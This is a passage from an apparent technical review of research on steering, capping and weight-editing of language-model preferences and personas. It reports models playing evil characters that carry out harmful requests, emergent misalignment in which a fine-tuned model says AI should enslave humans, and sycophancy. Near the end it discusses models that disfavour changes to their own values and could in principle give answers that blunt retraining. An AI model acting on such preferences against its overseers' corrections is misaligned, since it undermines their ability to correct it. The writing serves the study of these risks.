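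Next they applied the probe fitted to the Assistant's utilities to Gemma's activations as it played the other characters. The probe's scores correlated with the evil character's utilities at 0.243. If the probe only detected tasks that the Assistant likes, that correlation should have been about −0.146, which is the correlation between the Assistant's utilities and the evil character's.

A probe fitted to one of the seven characters predicted another character's preferences better than the first character's utilities did. This was true for all 42 combinations of training and test character, and the average correlation was about 0.44.

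The result for the evil character is real but small. A correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in his utilities. A fixed list of scores could also exceed the baseline by chance. One that correlated with the Assistant's utilities at 0.867, as the probe's did, could correlate with the evil character's at up to about 0.37 if its errors happened to line up with his utilities. Chance is unlikely to produce that alignment in all 42 comparisons, though they aren't independent, because they share probes and tasks.

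However, the characters don't share everything. In the 30 pairs that leave out the Assistant, a probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the preferences of the character it was fitted to, but only 0.43 with those of the character it was meant to predict. Fitting a probe to several characters improved its predictions for unseen ones. With the number of tasks held at 2,000, the average correlation for an unseen character rose from 0.49 with one character in the fitting data to 0.71 with four.

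Probes fitted to the contrarian transferred best to other characters, even though they were the least accurate at predicting the contrarian's own preferences. Probes fitted to the slacker transferred worst but were the most accurate on the slacker's own preferences, perhaps because task length is easy to detect but matters little to the other characters.

Gilg and colleagues also looked for signs of a single agent underlying all the characters. If that agent resembled the Assistant, the probes' errors should have leaned towards the Assistant's preferences whichever characters were involved. But the errors leaned slightly more towards the mathematician's preferences than the Assistant's, and about as much towards Aura's and the strategist's. This is evidence against an underlying agent that resembles the Assistant. However, the shoggoth that Marks and colleagues describe could have goals unlike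 any character's, and this test would miss them.

### Steering a character against its tastes

Gilg and colleagues also repeated their steering experiment while Gemma played each of the six characters, still using the Assistant's preference vector. On average, the chance of choosing the steered task rose from about 5% at the most negative steering strength to 95% at the most positive. The evil character chose harmless tasks when steered towards them.

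That last result helps answer the objection that the vector might only make Gemma follow its character description more closely. If so, the evil character should have moved towards the harmful task whichever task the researchers steered. Moving the description to an earlier message made little difference. The evil character's chance of picking the steered task then ranged from 10% to 90%, instead of 6% to 94%.

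So one direction can control the choices of all the characters tested, but they may still work out their preferences in different ways. Each could evaluate the tasks separately and pass the results to a common final step, and steering that step would change every character's choices. In the earlier deletion experiment, the Assistant made nearly the same choices without this direction, so the characters may not normally rely on it even though it can change what they choose.

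When Gemma wrote freely instead of choosing between two tasks, the same vector affected the characters differently. Gilg and colleagues had a language model grade how evil the replies were. At a strength of +0.03, the evil character's score on questions about himself rose from 3.14 to 4.9, while the Assistant's stayed at the bottom of the scale. The evil character also went from carrying out none of the harmful requests to 95% of them, while the Assistant carried out 45% at the same strength.

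Part of this change probably comes from weaker refusals. When the researchers asked the evil character what makes a meaningful life, the unsteered model refused to play him and recommended empathy, while the steered model answered in character and praised betrayal. The vector may therefore have done more to make the model willing to play the character than to make the character worse. The risk for a developer is much the same either way, because a setting that looks tolerable in tests on the Assistant could be far more harmful once a user asks for a villain.

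### Characters in the weights

All of these characters came from prompts, so they used the same weights. To see whether fine-tuning would change the results, Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist, using 1,485 examples. The trained model picked the harmful task in 78% of the relevant pairs. They also tested eleven characters that other researchers had trained into Llama-3.1-8B, including one that hides malice in seemingly helpful advice.

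| Character | Model | Source | Its utilities against the Assistant's | Its utilities against the Assistant probe's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | Gemma-3-27B | Prompt | −0.146 | 0.243 |
| Hidden malice | Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuning | −0.14 | 0.25 |
| Sadist | Qwen-3.5-122B | Fine-tuning | Not given | −0.10 |

Transfer in the other direction was also close to zero for the sadist, whose probe correlated with the Assistant's utilities at 0.05. Gilg and colleagues read this as a clear negative result and suggest that fine-tuning may have installed preferences that are partly separate from the Assistant's. On Llama, however, the Assistant's probe beat the baseline for all eleven characters, so fine-tuning alone doesn't destroy the overlap. The comparison used the best of five layers for each character, which favours the probe.

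The sadist's result is harder to interpret because the table omits its baseline. Transfer to the evil character counted as a success because the probe's score of 0.243 was well above the baseline of −0.146. The sadist's favourite topics are roughly the Assistant's least favourite, so a probe that only tracked the Assistant's preferences would score below zero on the sadist, possibly far below. The actual score of −0.10 might therefore reflect some shared representation of preference.

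The model may also matter more than the fine-tuning. Gilg and colleagues compared the seven prompted characters only on Gemma, and sharing seems weaker on Qwen even with prompts. An evil prompt narrowed the gap between the probe's scores for harmless and harmful tasks on Qwen but didn't reverse it. On Gemma it did reverse the gap, but only when the researchers read the probe at the end of a reply that had carried out the task. They suggest that a smaller model may fit its characters into a shared space, while a larger one represents them separately. If so, an edit that carries over between roles in today's mid-sized models might not in larger ones.

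### A direction can change its meaning

Characters can also change in the middle of a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed a direction for factual truth in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes/no questions with an answer already attached and fitted a classifier to separate the true answers from the false ones. They then calculated

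$$\text{margin}=\sum_i \left[\phi(q_i,a_i^{+})-\phi(q_i,a_i^{-})\right],$$

where $\phi$ is the classifier's score, $q_i$ is a question, and $a_i^{+}$ and $a_i^{-}$ are its true and false answers. If the true answer to a question scores 2 and the false one −1, that question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 1, it adds −2, which means that the direction now marks the falsehood as true.

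When the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day", as in the children's game, and showed it a few reversed answers, the margin became negative. A direction for ethical answers also reversed. These directions may only ever have tracked which answer the situation called for. To test this, the researchers refitted the truth direction with opposite-day examples included, so that it had to work whether or not the game was on.

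They then replayed two scripted conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it preaches about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but reversed for questions about the topic of each conversation. Gemma's accuracy in answering questions about chakras also fell from 77.8% to 0%, while on general questions it fell only from 99% to 95%.

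The change seems to come from playing a role. In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the representations shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. A science-fiction story about a conscious language model changed them much less. Lampinen and colleagues therefore doubt that the model has revised its beliefs in any deeper sense.

The steering test is the most worrying result for anyone planning a fixed edit. The researchers found a direction that pushed Gemma towards answering "yes" when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, steering along the same direction pushed its answers about chakras towards "no". Steering still worked as intended after the conversation about consciousness. A developer who had checked only that conversation would have thought the method was safe.

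Suppose adding $\alpha v$ to the activations changes the log-odds of a choice by $\alpha s(c)$, where $s(c)$ is the model's sensitivity to $v$ in context $c$. A developer measures $s$ in short test conversations and gets +1. If $s$ is −1 after a long role-play, the edit lowers the odds of the choice it was meant to promote, and a larger $\alpha$ lowers them further. The developer would have to measure $s$ throughout the conversation or use a direction whose effect is stable across contexts.

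Gilg and colleagues' vector may be such a direction, since it kept its effect on choices under all six characters. But they introduced each character with a short description, at most one exchange before the choice, so their results are weak evidence about a role that develops over many messages. Lampinen and colleagues' evidence is also limited, because they studied facts more than values, used only a few conversations, and steered at a different token from the one used for their main measurements. They also don't know what mechanism causes the reversals.

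### Holding a model to the Assistant

If an edit is reliable only while the model plays the Assistant, a developer could try to keep the model in that role. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues developed a way to do this in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), working with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They are a different team from the one that found the Valence-Assent Axis.

The researchers began with 275 roles, from consultant and lawyer to ghost and leviathan. For each role, they combined five instructions with 240 questions and recorded the model's activations as it answered. A second language model checked whether the answers were in character. They averaged the activations over the answers that passed to get one vector for each role. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the default Assistant minus the average for the roles the model fully adopted.

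The axis is close to the direction along which the roles differ most, as found by principal component analysis. The Assistant lies near one extreme, with evaluators and consultants towards the same end and bards and ghosts towards the other. When the researchers steered Qwen away from the Assistant and told it to be an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Part of the axis exists before a model is trained to be the Assistant, since steering base models along it produced more speakers who described themselves as therapists or consultants.

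To study "persona drift", Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis in conversations about coding or writing, and moved away when a user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. The latest user message predicted 53–77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its last reply. This suggests that a model's position depends more on the latest message than on a gradual buildup. In one conversation, Qwen began as a broker of illegal stock tips. After several ordinary how-to questions, it was back in the Assistant's range, and it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

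Their remedy, activation capping, changes the activations only when they fall too low on the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0).$$

Here $v$ is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the position of the activations $h$ along it, and $\tau$ is the minimum position allowed. If $\tau$ is 5, the formula adds $2v$ to activations at position 3, which moves them to 5, and leaves activations at position 7 unchanged.

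Capping a single layer had little effect, so the researchers capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The best threshold was close to the average for normal Assistant replies, which means the cap also adjusts many replies that haven't drifted.

On 1,100 prompts that use a character to extract harmful answers, capping cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60%. It also improved several conversations that had gone badly. For example, Qwen called a user with worried relatives a pioneer of a new kind of mind, but it stopped encouraging the delusion when capping was applied.

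Capability scores held steady or rose slightly on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Qwen, for example, went from 81% to 83% on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. These figures probably make the intervention look slightly better than it is, because Lu and colleagues used the same tests to choose the layers and the threshold. None of the four tests measures fiction or role-play, where a loss might appear, since requests for a particular author's voice were among the messages that moved models away from the Assistant.

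### Is a stable character enough?

Lu and colleagues measured harmful replies and test scores, but not choices between options, and they left the link between characters and detailed preferences to future work. There are good reasons to doubt that keeping a model's character stable would be enough to make its preferences consistent.

The Assistant character is inconsistent too. GPT-4o was in this default character when its choice between $3,000 and a car depended on which came first, and there is no obvious reason why keeping a model in character would remove that effect. The axis also reduces a character to one number. Lu and colleagues found that an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, although the demon gives more harmful answers. A cap could keep that number steady while the model's preferences changed in ways it doesn't capture.

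How much consistency to ask for also depends on which entity is supposed to have the preferences. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which entity connected with a language model would be its mind, if any. Their three main candidates are a running instance of the model, a persona within one instance, and a persona that belongs to the model as a whole. We can ask the same question about preferences even if we doubt that language models have minds. If preferences belong to a persona, the Assistant and the villain can disagree without either being inconsistent. If they belong to a persona within a single instance, even two Assistants in separate conversations could consistently disagree. Whatever the right answer about minds, a developer who sells one product to millions of people will want more agreement than that.

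Capping could still help when a model's preferences change because a conversation has become emotional or strange, rather than because someone asked for the change. Researchers could test this by pausing such a conversation after each message, offering the model the same pairs of options in both orders, and comparing the fitted utilities with and without the cap. The options should include some related to the subject of the conversation. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, the model's answers about chakras reversed during the chakra conversation while its general knowledge stayed almost intact, so a list of unrelated options, such as kayaks and asteroids, might miss the change completely.

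## Can a preference be rewritten in the weights?

An edit to a model's weights is present in every copy of the edited model and in every conversation, whereas steering and capping work only while an operator applies them. Researchers developed the best-known editing methods to change facts a model had learned, such as which city a landmark is in, and later tried them on moral judgements and behaviour.

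### Editing a fact

The standard example is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They developed it on GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. To find where the model recalls a fact, they ran it three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the tokens that name the subject, which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one activation from the first run. This form of activation patching is called causal tracing.

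Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

Meng and colleagues concluded that the feed-forward parts of the middle layers work like a store of key–value pairs. For example, the key $k$ is a vector that the network computes when it processes "Space Needle", and the value $v$ is a vector that encodes what the network has learned about the Space Needle. A weight matrix $W$ turns the key into the value, so $v = Wk$.

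To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first averages the key over several texts that end with the name, which gives $k_*$. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". Finally, it replaces $W$ with

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

The new matrix returns $v_*$ for the key $k_*$ and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible. The matrix $C$, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, describes the keys the layer usually receives. The change is "rank one" because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

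Suppose keys have two numbers, values have one, and $W = (2, 1)$. The key (1, 1) gives the value 3. If $C$ is the identity matrix, ROME would raise this value to 5 by changing $W$ to (3, 2). The key (1, −1) still gives 1, but the key (1, 0) now gives 3 instead of 2. An edit therefore affects other subjects to the extent that their keys resemble the edited one. If the second number were typically twice as large as the first in ordinary text, ROME would change the first weight more, giving (3.6, 1.4), because other values depend less on that weight.

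Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false facts one at a time. They counted how often the new answer became more probable than the old one, for the prompt used in the edit and for paraphrases of it. They also checked how often the old answer remained more probable for similar subjects, where it was still correct.

| Method (GPT-2 XL) | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects still correct |
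|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with small changes only | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Both versions of fine-tuning also changed only one layer, so ROME's advantage comes from how it changes the weights, not just from changing fewer of them.

In one example, Meng and colleagues edited the model to change the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The model then described him working with the physician Joseph Lister and credited him with inventing the first vaccine, though the edit included neither detail. Meng and colleagues warn that details the model fills in to suit an edit are likely to be false. The model still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit. The edits also work in only one direction. Changing the answer to "The Space Needle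 is in" doesn't change the answer to "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a second edit.

### One changed choice can create hundreds of cycles

An ideal edit to a fact changes one answer, however the question is worded, and leaves everything else alone. Editing a preference this way would make the model's preferences less consistent, because related preferences would stay the same.

Suppose a model ranks the 500 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* without any cycles, and an engineer reverses only its choice between the first and the last. The model now prefers the last outcome to the first, but it still prefers the first to each of the 498 in between, and each of those to the last, so each of the 498 forms a cycle with the first and last. To remove these cycles, the engineer has to change at least one more comparison for each outcome in between, which makes at least 499 changes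 in total. The engineer could move the last outcome to the top, move the first to the bottom, or move both towards the middle until they pass each other. All three would make the preferences consistent, so the engineer needs some other reason to choose between them.

Editing facts raises a similar problem. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) treats it as belief revision, which philosophers have studied for decades without agreeing on a method. When one belief changes, it is often unclear which others should change too. The researchers built a partly artificial set of facts for which they could calculate how an ideal reasoner would update, and edited language models did not reliably match those updates. They also point out that a language model may simulate many speakers, so whoever edits it has to decide whose beliefs to change. The same choice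 arises when editing the preferences of a model that can play many characters.

A test for edited preferences should therefore measure choices that follow from the edit as well as the edited answer. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) adapts the tests for factual edits to moral judgements, using more than 1,200 statements based on four ethical theories. An edit might change the last word of "Confessing to a mistake demonstrates accountability" to "self-incrimination", or make cheating in an exam illustrate "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". The benchmark also includes paraphrases and related prompts to detect unwanted changes. But its basic measure of success is whether the new word becomes the model's top prediction, so a model could succeed by completing the sentence with "creativity" and still advise students not to cheat.

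### Does knowing where something is stored help?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether causal tracing shows where to edit a model. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly, then edited each fact at several layers. ROME makes its changes in layers 4 to 9, as does its successor MEMIT, which can edit many facts at once and spreads each change over several layers. Edits in these layers worked even though many of the facts seemed to be stored elsewhere.

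At layer 6, which ROME normally edits in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages overstate the result, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and several other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening one the model already knew, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. It helped most in an artificial task designed to resemble tracing, where the edit makes the model give the right answer to a noisy prompt.

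They suggest this happens because each layer adds information to the residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. If so, a successful edit is only weak evidence of where a fact is stored. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines this reverse question.

Hase and colleagues used only short factual statements, and preferences may behave differently. But the steering experiments on Gemma-3-27B showed a similar mismatch, since the layer where a probe read preferences best was not the layer where steering changed them most. An engineer editing a preference would do better to try several layers and compare the results than to choose one based on where the preference seems to be. Tracing can still help with other decisions, such as which token to edit. It drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better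 than at other tokens.

### Changing how much a promise counts

Preferences often depend on how a system weighs one consideration against another. In *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, Ji (2026) edited such a trade-off in small models built for the purpose. The work is part of a line of research in which a language model analyzes another network's weights and proposes changes to them.

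In the main experiment, a small transformer read descriptions of two workshops. It worked out how many people each would help, and whether the organisers had made an ordinary promise to run it, a formal pledge, or neither. A separate final step then gave each workshop the score

$$\text{score} = n + w,$$

where $n$ is the number of people helped and $w$ is a learned weight for the type of commitment. After training, $w$ was about 12 for a promise and 24 for a pledge. The test cases differed by at most six people, so the model should always have kept its commitments.

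Ji lowered the weight for a promise to 2.5 and the weight for a pledge to 4.5. A promised workshop for three people then scored 5.5, enough to beat an unpromised workshop for five but not one for six. A pledged workshop for three scored 7.5, so it still beat the workshop for six and lost only to one for eight or more. The table gives the share of cases in which the model made the intended choice in both orders of the options, averaged over six training runs.

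| Edit | Promise kept, gap of 1–2 | Promise overridden, gap of 3–6 | Pledge kept, gap of 1–4 | Pledge overridden, gap of 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 8.3% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Promise weight lowered | 91.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Promise and pledge weights lowered | 91.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.3% |
| Copy the answer to "which helps more people?" | 0.0% | 100.0% | 16.7% | 83.3% |
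| Random change of the same size | 56.7% | 47.5% | 97.9% | 6.7% |

The fourth row shows why Ji tested small gaps as well as large ones. Copying the answer to a factual question works as well as the real edit when the larger group should win, but it also makes the model break promises it should keep. Ji had made the same kind of substitution in an earlier experiment with a different classifier, by copying one column of weights over another. The model went from choosing the larger group in 0% of conflicts to choosing it in 100%, with no loss on factual questions, so the edit would have looked like a complete success on a test that rewarded only that choice.

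The main edit also made some choices depend on the order of the options. The new weights differ by exactly 2, so a pledged workshop ties with a promised one that helps two more people, and the software breaks ties in favour of the first option. Ji counted 36 new failures of this kind, and overall consistency between orders fell from 98.1% to 96.8%. A slightly different weight, such as 4.6, would have avoided these ties. The errors on large gaps with pledges occurred because the model sometimes read a room number as the number of people, which no change to its priorities could correct.

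Ji also compared targeted changes with a single step of ordinary training in a simpler network. A step large enough to switch 97.9% of the conflicts also lowered the network's accuracy at identifying the larger group from 100% to 85.2%. Training over many smaller steps might do less damage.

These results show that an edit can change one priority without affecting nearby choices when the editor knows which number represents that priority. Ji built the model to make that number visible, and leaves open whether anyone could find and edit an equivalent mechanism in an ordinary language model.

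### Moral edits that spread

In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) used ROME and other editing methods to change the ethical behaviour of language models. They collected 1,001 scenarios from ten datasets, ranging from everyday manners to dilemmas without a clear answer. Some edits changed what the model would do in a scenario, and others changed how it judged an act. ROME and a restricted form of fine-tuning were highly effective at making models behave either better or worse in the chosen scenario.

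They then made a single edit and tested the model on other scenarios. Its accuracy on moral questions shifted broadly, again in either direction. Judgements about justice and virtue changed most easily, while those about duties were harder to change.

This broad shift looks like the opposite of the problem with facts, where edits often fail to reach related statements, but it isn't necessarily consistent. Huang and colleagues define a successful edit as one that changes the target and leaves the model's answers to all other inputs unchanged, so the shift is a failure by their definition. Under a different goal, such as making a model more honest in general, it would count as a success only if the changes followed from that goal.

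Some of the spread could also have simpler explanations. An edit that makes a model call one harmful act acceptable might make it call every act acceptable. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong acts, the model's accuracy would then fall to 50%, even if it had acquired no new values. A fall well below 50% would be better evidence of reversed values. For edits meant to improve behaviour, researchers could check whether the model condemns more acts of every kind or only more of the wrong ones. They could also look for cycles in the edited model's choices, since accuracy on separate scenarios doesn't reveal them.

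### Training towards a citizen assembly

A developer can also train the model on the preferences it should have, without first finding where preferences are located in the weights. Mazeika and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They took the target preferences from a simulated citizen assembly, modelled on real ones in which randomly selected members of the public deliberate on political questions.

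For each question, they drew six profiles from US census data and randomly made each citizen a Democrat or a Republican. A larger language model played the citizens and voted on which of two outcomes was better. If $p$ is the share of votes for the first outcome, training minimised

$$-p\log P(o_1)-(1-p)\log P(o_2),$$

where $P(o_1)$ and $P(o_2)$ are the probabilities that the trained model gives to the two answers. The loss is lowest when these match the vote, so a vote of four to two teaches the model to choose the first outcome 67% of the time. A second term penalised changes to the model's activations on general text, to protect its other abilities.

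The model's agreement with the majority vote rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions held back from training. Mazeika and colleagues also report a visible reduction in political bias, measured by the model's utilities for policy proposals.

The increase shows that training changed many of the model's choices, including choices between outcomes it hadn't seen paired. But the researchers split the data by question rather than by outcome. They built 12,746 questions from 373 outcomes and trained on 10,196 of those questions, so each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average. A model could do well on the test by learning a new score for each familiar outcome. To test whether it had learned the assembly's values more generally, researchers would have to keep whole outcomes, or better, whole subjects, out of the training data.

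The choice of target also limits how consistent the result can be. Each question had its own six voters, so the votes did not come from one fixed group. If 60% of the population prefers an outcome, six random citizens will produce a majority for it only 54% of the time, a tie 28% of the time and a majority against it 18% of the time. Even in a fixed group where every voter has a consistent ranking, majority votes can form cycles, as in the earlier example with three rankings. The simulated citizens also voted without discussing the question, which is closer to a small poll than to a deliberative assembly. And because the model is trained to match the share of votes, it learns to vary its answers on divisive questions. That may represent disagreement fairly, but it conflicts with requiring a system to always make the same choice.

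Mazeika and colleagues describe their method as rewriting the model's utilities, but their evidence is mostly behavioural. They froze the final step that converts activations into token scores, so the training must have changed activations earlier in the network. Those changes could just be a new way of answering questions that offer options A and B. They don't report fitting a probe to the trained model, which could show whether the model's internal representation of utility had changed along with its choices.

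Their other measure is how often the model's open-ended answers name the option with the highest fitted utility. This rate fell from 36.6% to 30.0%, which they describe as mostly preserved. The result suggests that the trained model's open-ended answers still have some connection with its forced choices, but the connection was weak before training and the rate fell by nearly a fifth. A deeper change to the model's utilities should shift its open-ended answers in the same direction as its forced choices. An average across questions can't show whether that happened, because many of the answers could have stayed the same throughout. Researchers could instead pick questions where the option with the highest utility changed after training, and count how often the model names the old option and the new one.

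### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change preferences that the training examples never mention. Jan Betley and colleagues showed this in work on emergent misalignment that appeared in 2025 and then in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no harmful or hostile answers to these questions.

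In a control experiment, the examples contained the same kind of insecure code, but the user requested it for a class on computer security. Training on these examples didn't produce the broad change. The effect therefore depended on what the examples implied about the assistant that wrote the code, not just on the code itself. This fits the persona selection model from the previous section, since an assistant that secretly gives someone unsafe code is more likely to be malicious than one that helps a teacher.

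Editing preferences through training is risky because a model can learn a character from the training set as well as the choices in it. A developer who trains a model to prefer short-term rewards might also make it more reckless in conversation. The new preferences might not be consistent either. Betley and colleagues' models still gave acceptable answers most of the time, so the same model could behave well in one run and badly in the next.

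*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use interpretability to limit such effects. The vector for a trait such as malice or flattery is the difference between a model's average activations under instructions that encourage the trait and under instructions that suppress it.

A developer can also add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards, instead of steering against the trait once training is over. Suppose the training examples push the model 3 units along the malice vector. If steering supplies those 3 units, the weights don't have to change in that direction to fit the examples, and the model returns to its starting point when steering stops. If steering supplies only 2, the weights may change to supply the remaining unit. Chen and colleagues found that steering during fine-tuning limited the growth of unwanted traits while largely preserving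 general ability. But the developer has to know which trait to guard against, and a vector for malice may do nothing to stop a change in how the model ranks jobs or cities.

The method requires the developer to know only a direction along which training should not move the model, whereas ROME requires knowing which weights hold the preference. It could plausibly be combined with the citizen-assembly method, with the assembly supplying the choices to learn and persona vectors protecting traits that should stay the same.

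### Will the new preference last?

An edit lasts until someone changes the model's weights again, but developers often train models further. Later training could weaken an edit even without changing the edited matrix. In the toy key–value store, the edited matrix $W = (3, 2)$ returns 5 for the key (1, 1). If further training changes earlier layers so that the same subject now produces the key (1, 0.5), the matrix returns 4, and part of the edit is lost. Training could also change the matrix directly, or change how later layers respond to the value.

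How much of this happens depends on the training data. Training on legal contracts might not affect a preference between jokes, but the insecure-code experiment shows that training can change behavior that seems unrelated to the data. The only safe approach is to repeat the tests of choice after every round of training.

Someone may also remove an edit deliberately. ROME's change has an unusually simple form, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how that form can help identify the edited layer. This is useful for detecting malicious edits, but someone who obtains the weights could use the same method to look for a beneficial one.

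A different worry is that a capable system might object to having its preferences changed. Mazeika and colleagues looked for signs of this by asking models to compare outcomes that included changes to their own preferences. Suppose a model prefers a fall in global poverty to a kayak. A "reversal" outcome describes a future in which it prefers the kayak. The severity of the reversal is the present difference in utility,

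$$\Delta = |U(o_1)-U(o_2)|.$$

Mazeika and colleagues then measured the correlation between the severity of each reversal and the utility the model assigned to it. A strongly negative correlation means that the model tends to assign lower utility to more severe reversals. The correlation was lower in larger models, which suggests that they have stronger preferences against major changes to their values. The researchers say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

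It may not even show that the models are attached to their own preferences. Most people would also dislike a future in which a powerful AI valued a kayak above a large fall in poverty, because the new preference is bad. Larger models may be better at recognising bad preferences. To test this, researchers could ask models to rate reversals that most people would welcome, such as a model no longer placing an AI's existence above human well-being. If larger models also rated those reversals low, the case for attachment would be much stronger.

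Whether such a rating could interfere with an edit depends on the method. ROME computes its change from the weights and a chosen target, and in the citizen-assembly experiment the researchers supplied the answers that the model had to match. The model's opinion of the change doesn't affect either procedure. Reinforcement learning, however, rewards or penalises answers that the model produces, so a model that disliked a planned change could, in principle, give answers that made the change smaller.

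## Can consistency itself be trained or repaired?

Steering and weight edits usually aim to move a preference, for example to make a model more patient. A model can move in the intended direction and still be as inconsistent as before. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70%, and C over A 60%, so its preferences form a cycle. An edit that only makes it pick A over B more often would leave the cycle in place.

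On a Bradley–Terry scale, the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference between their scores, so the log-odds around any cycle sum to zero. In this example the log-odds are 0.847, 0.847 and 0.405, which sum to about 2.10, so no single scale can produce these choices. Suppose steering adds 1 to A's score wherever A appears.

| Choice | Before steering | Log-odds | After steering | Log-odds |
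|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 0.85 | 86% | 1.85 |
| B over C | 70% | 0.85 | 70% | 0.85 |
| C over A | 60% | 0.41 | 36% | −0.59 |

As in the earlier example of steering a cycle, the majority cycle disappears but the sum stays the same, here 2.10. A beats C only 64% of the time, but strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 86%. Stronger steering removed this kind of violation in the earlier example, but it never does here, because steering raises A's log-odds against B and against C by the same amount.

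The smallest change (in squared log-odds) that would bring the sum to zero is to subtract 0.70 from each of the three terms. A would then beat B 54% of the time, B would beat C 54% of the time, and A would beat C 57% of the time. The edit has to change how the model compares the options, because adjusting the scores of A, B and C cannot bring the sum to zero. This is harder than changing how much the model favours one option.

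Fine-tuning can in principle change any choice, including these. But most research on training for consistency has had a different goal, which is to make a model give the same answer when only an irrelevant part of the prompt changes.

### Training a model to ignore a cue

Language models tend to agree with a user's opinion even when it is wrong, which is called sycophancy. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) treat this as a failure of consistency. A model that correctly answers 4 when asked for 2 + 2 should still choose 4 after reading that a maths expert usually picks 5. They pair each clean prompt with a wrapped one that adds such a cue, and train the model to treat the second like the first.

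They compare two ways to do this. In output-based training, which James Chua and colleagues developed earlier, the model first answers the clean prompt. The researchers then fine-tune it to give the same answer, token by token, to the wrapped prompt. Activation-based training uses no answers at all. It minimises the squared distance between the model's activations on the two prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{average over } l,t \text{ of } \left\lVert h_{l,t}(\text{wrapped})-h^{0}_{l,t}(\text{clean})\right\rVert^2.$$

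Here $h_{l,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $l$ and token $t$, and $h^0$ comes from the model before training and stays fixed. If the clean activations at one token are (3, 1) and the wrapped ones are (3, 3), that token contributes 4 to the loss. Training lowers the loss by moving the wrapped activations towards the clean ones.

Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues used activation patching to check whether matching activations would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B on wrapped prompts while replacing its activations at every layer and prompt token with those from the clean prompts. The model avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% without patching. Patching only layer 20 gave 65%, so a change at that one layer must miss much of the cue's influence.

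The table shows the results of training, in percentages. The first three columns of figures show how often a model avoided the wrong answer a user had suggested. The last three show its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with no suggested answer.

| Model | Avoids sycophancy: untrained | Output-based | Activation-based | MMLU: untrained | Output-based | Activation-based |
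|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
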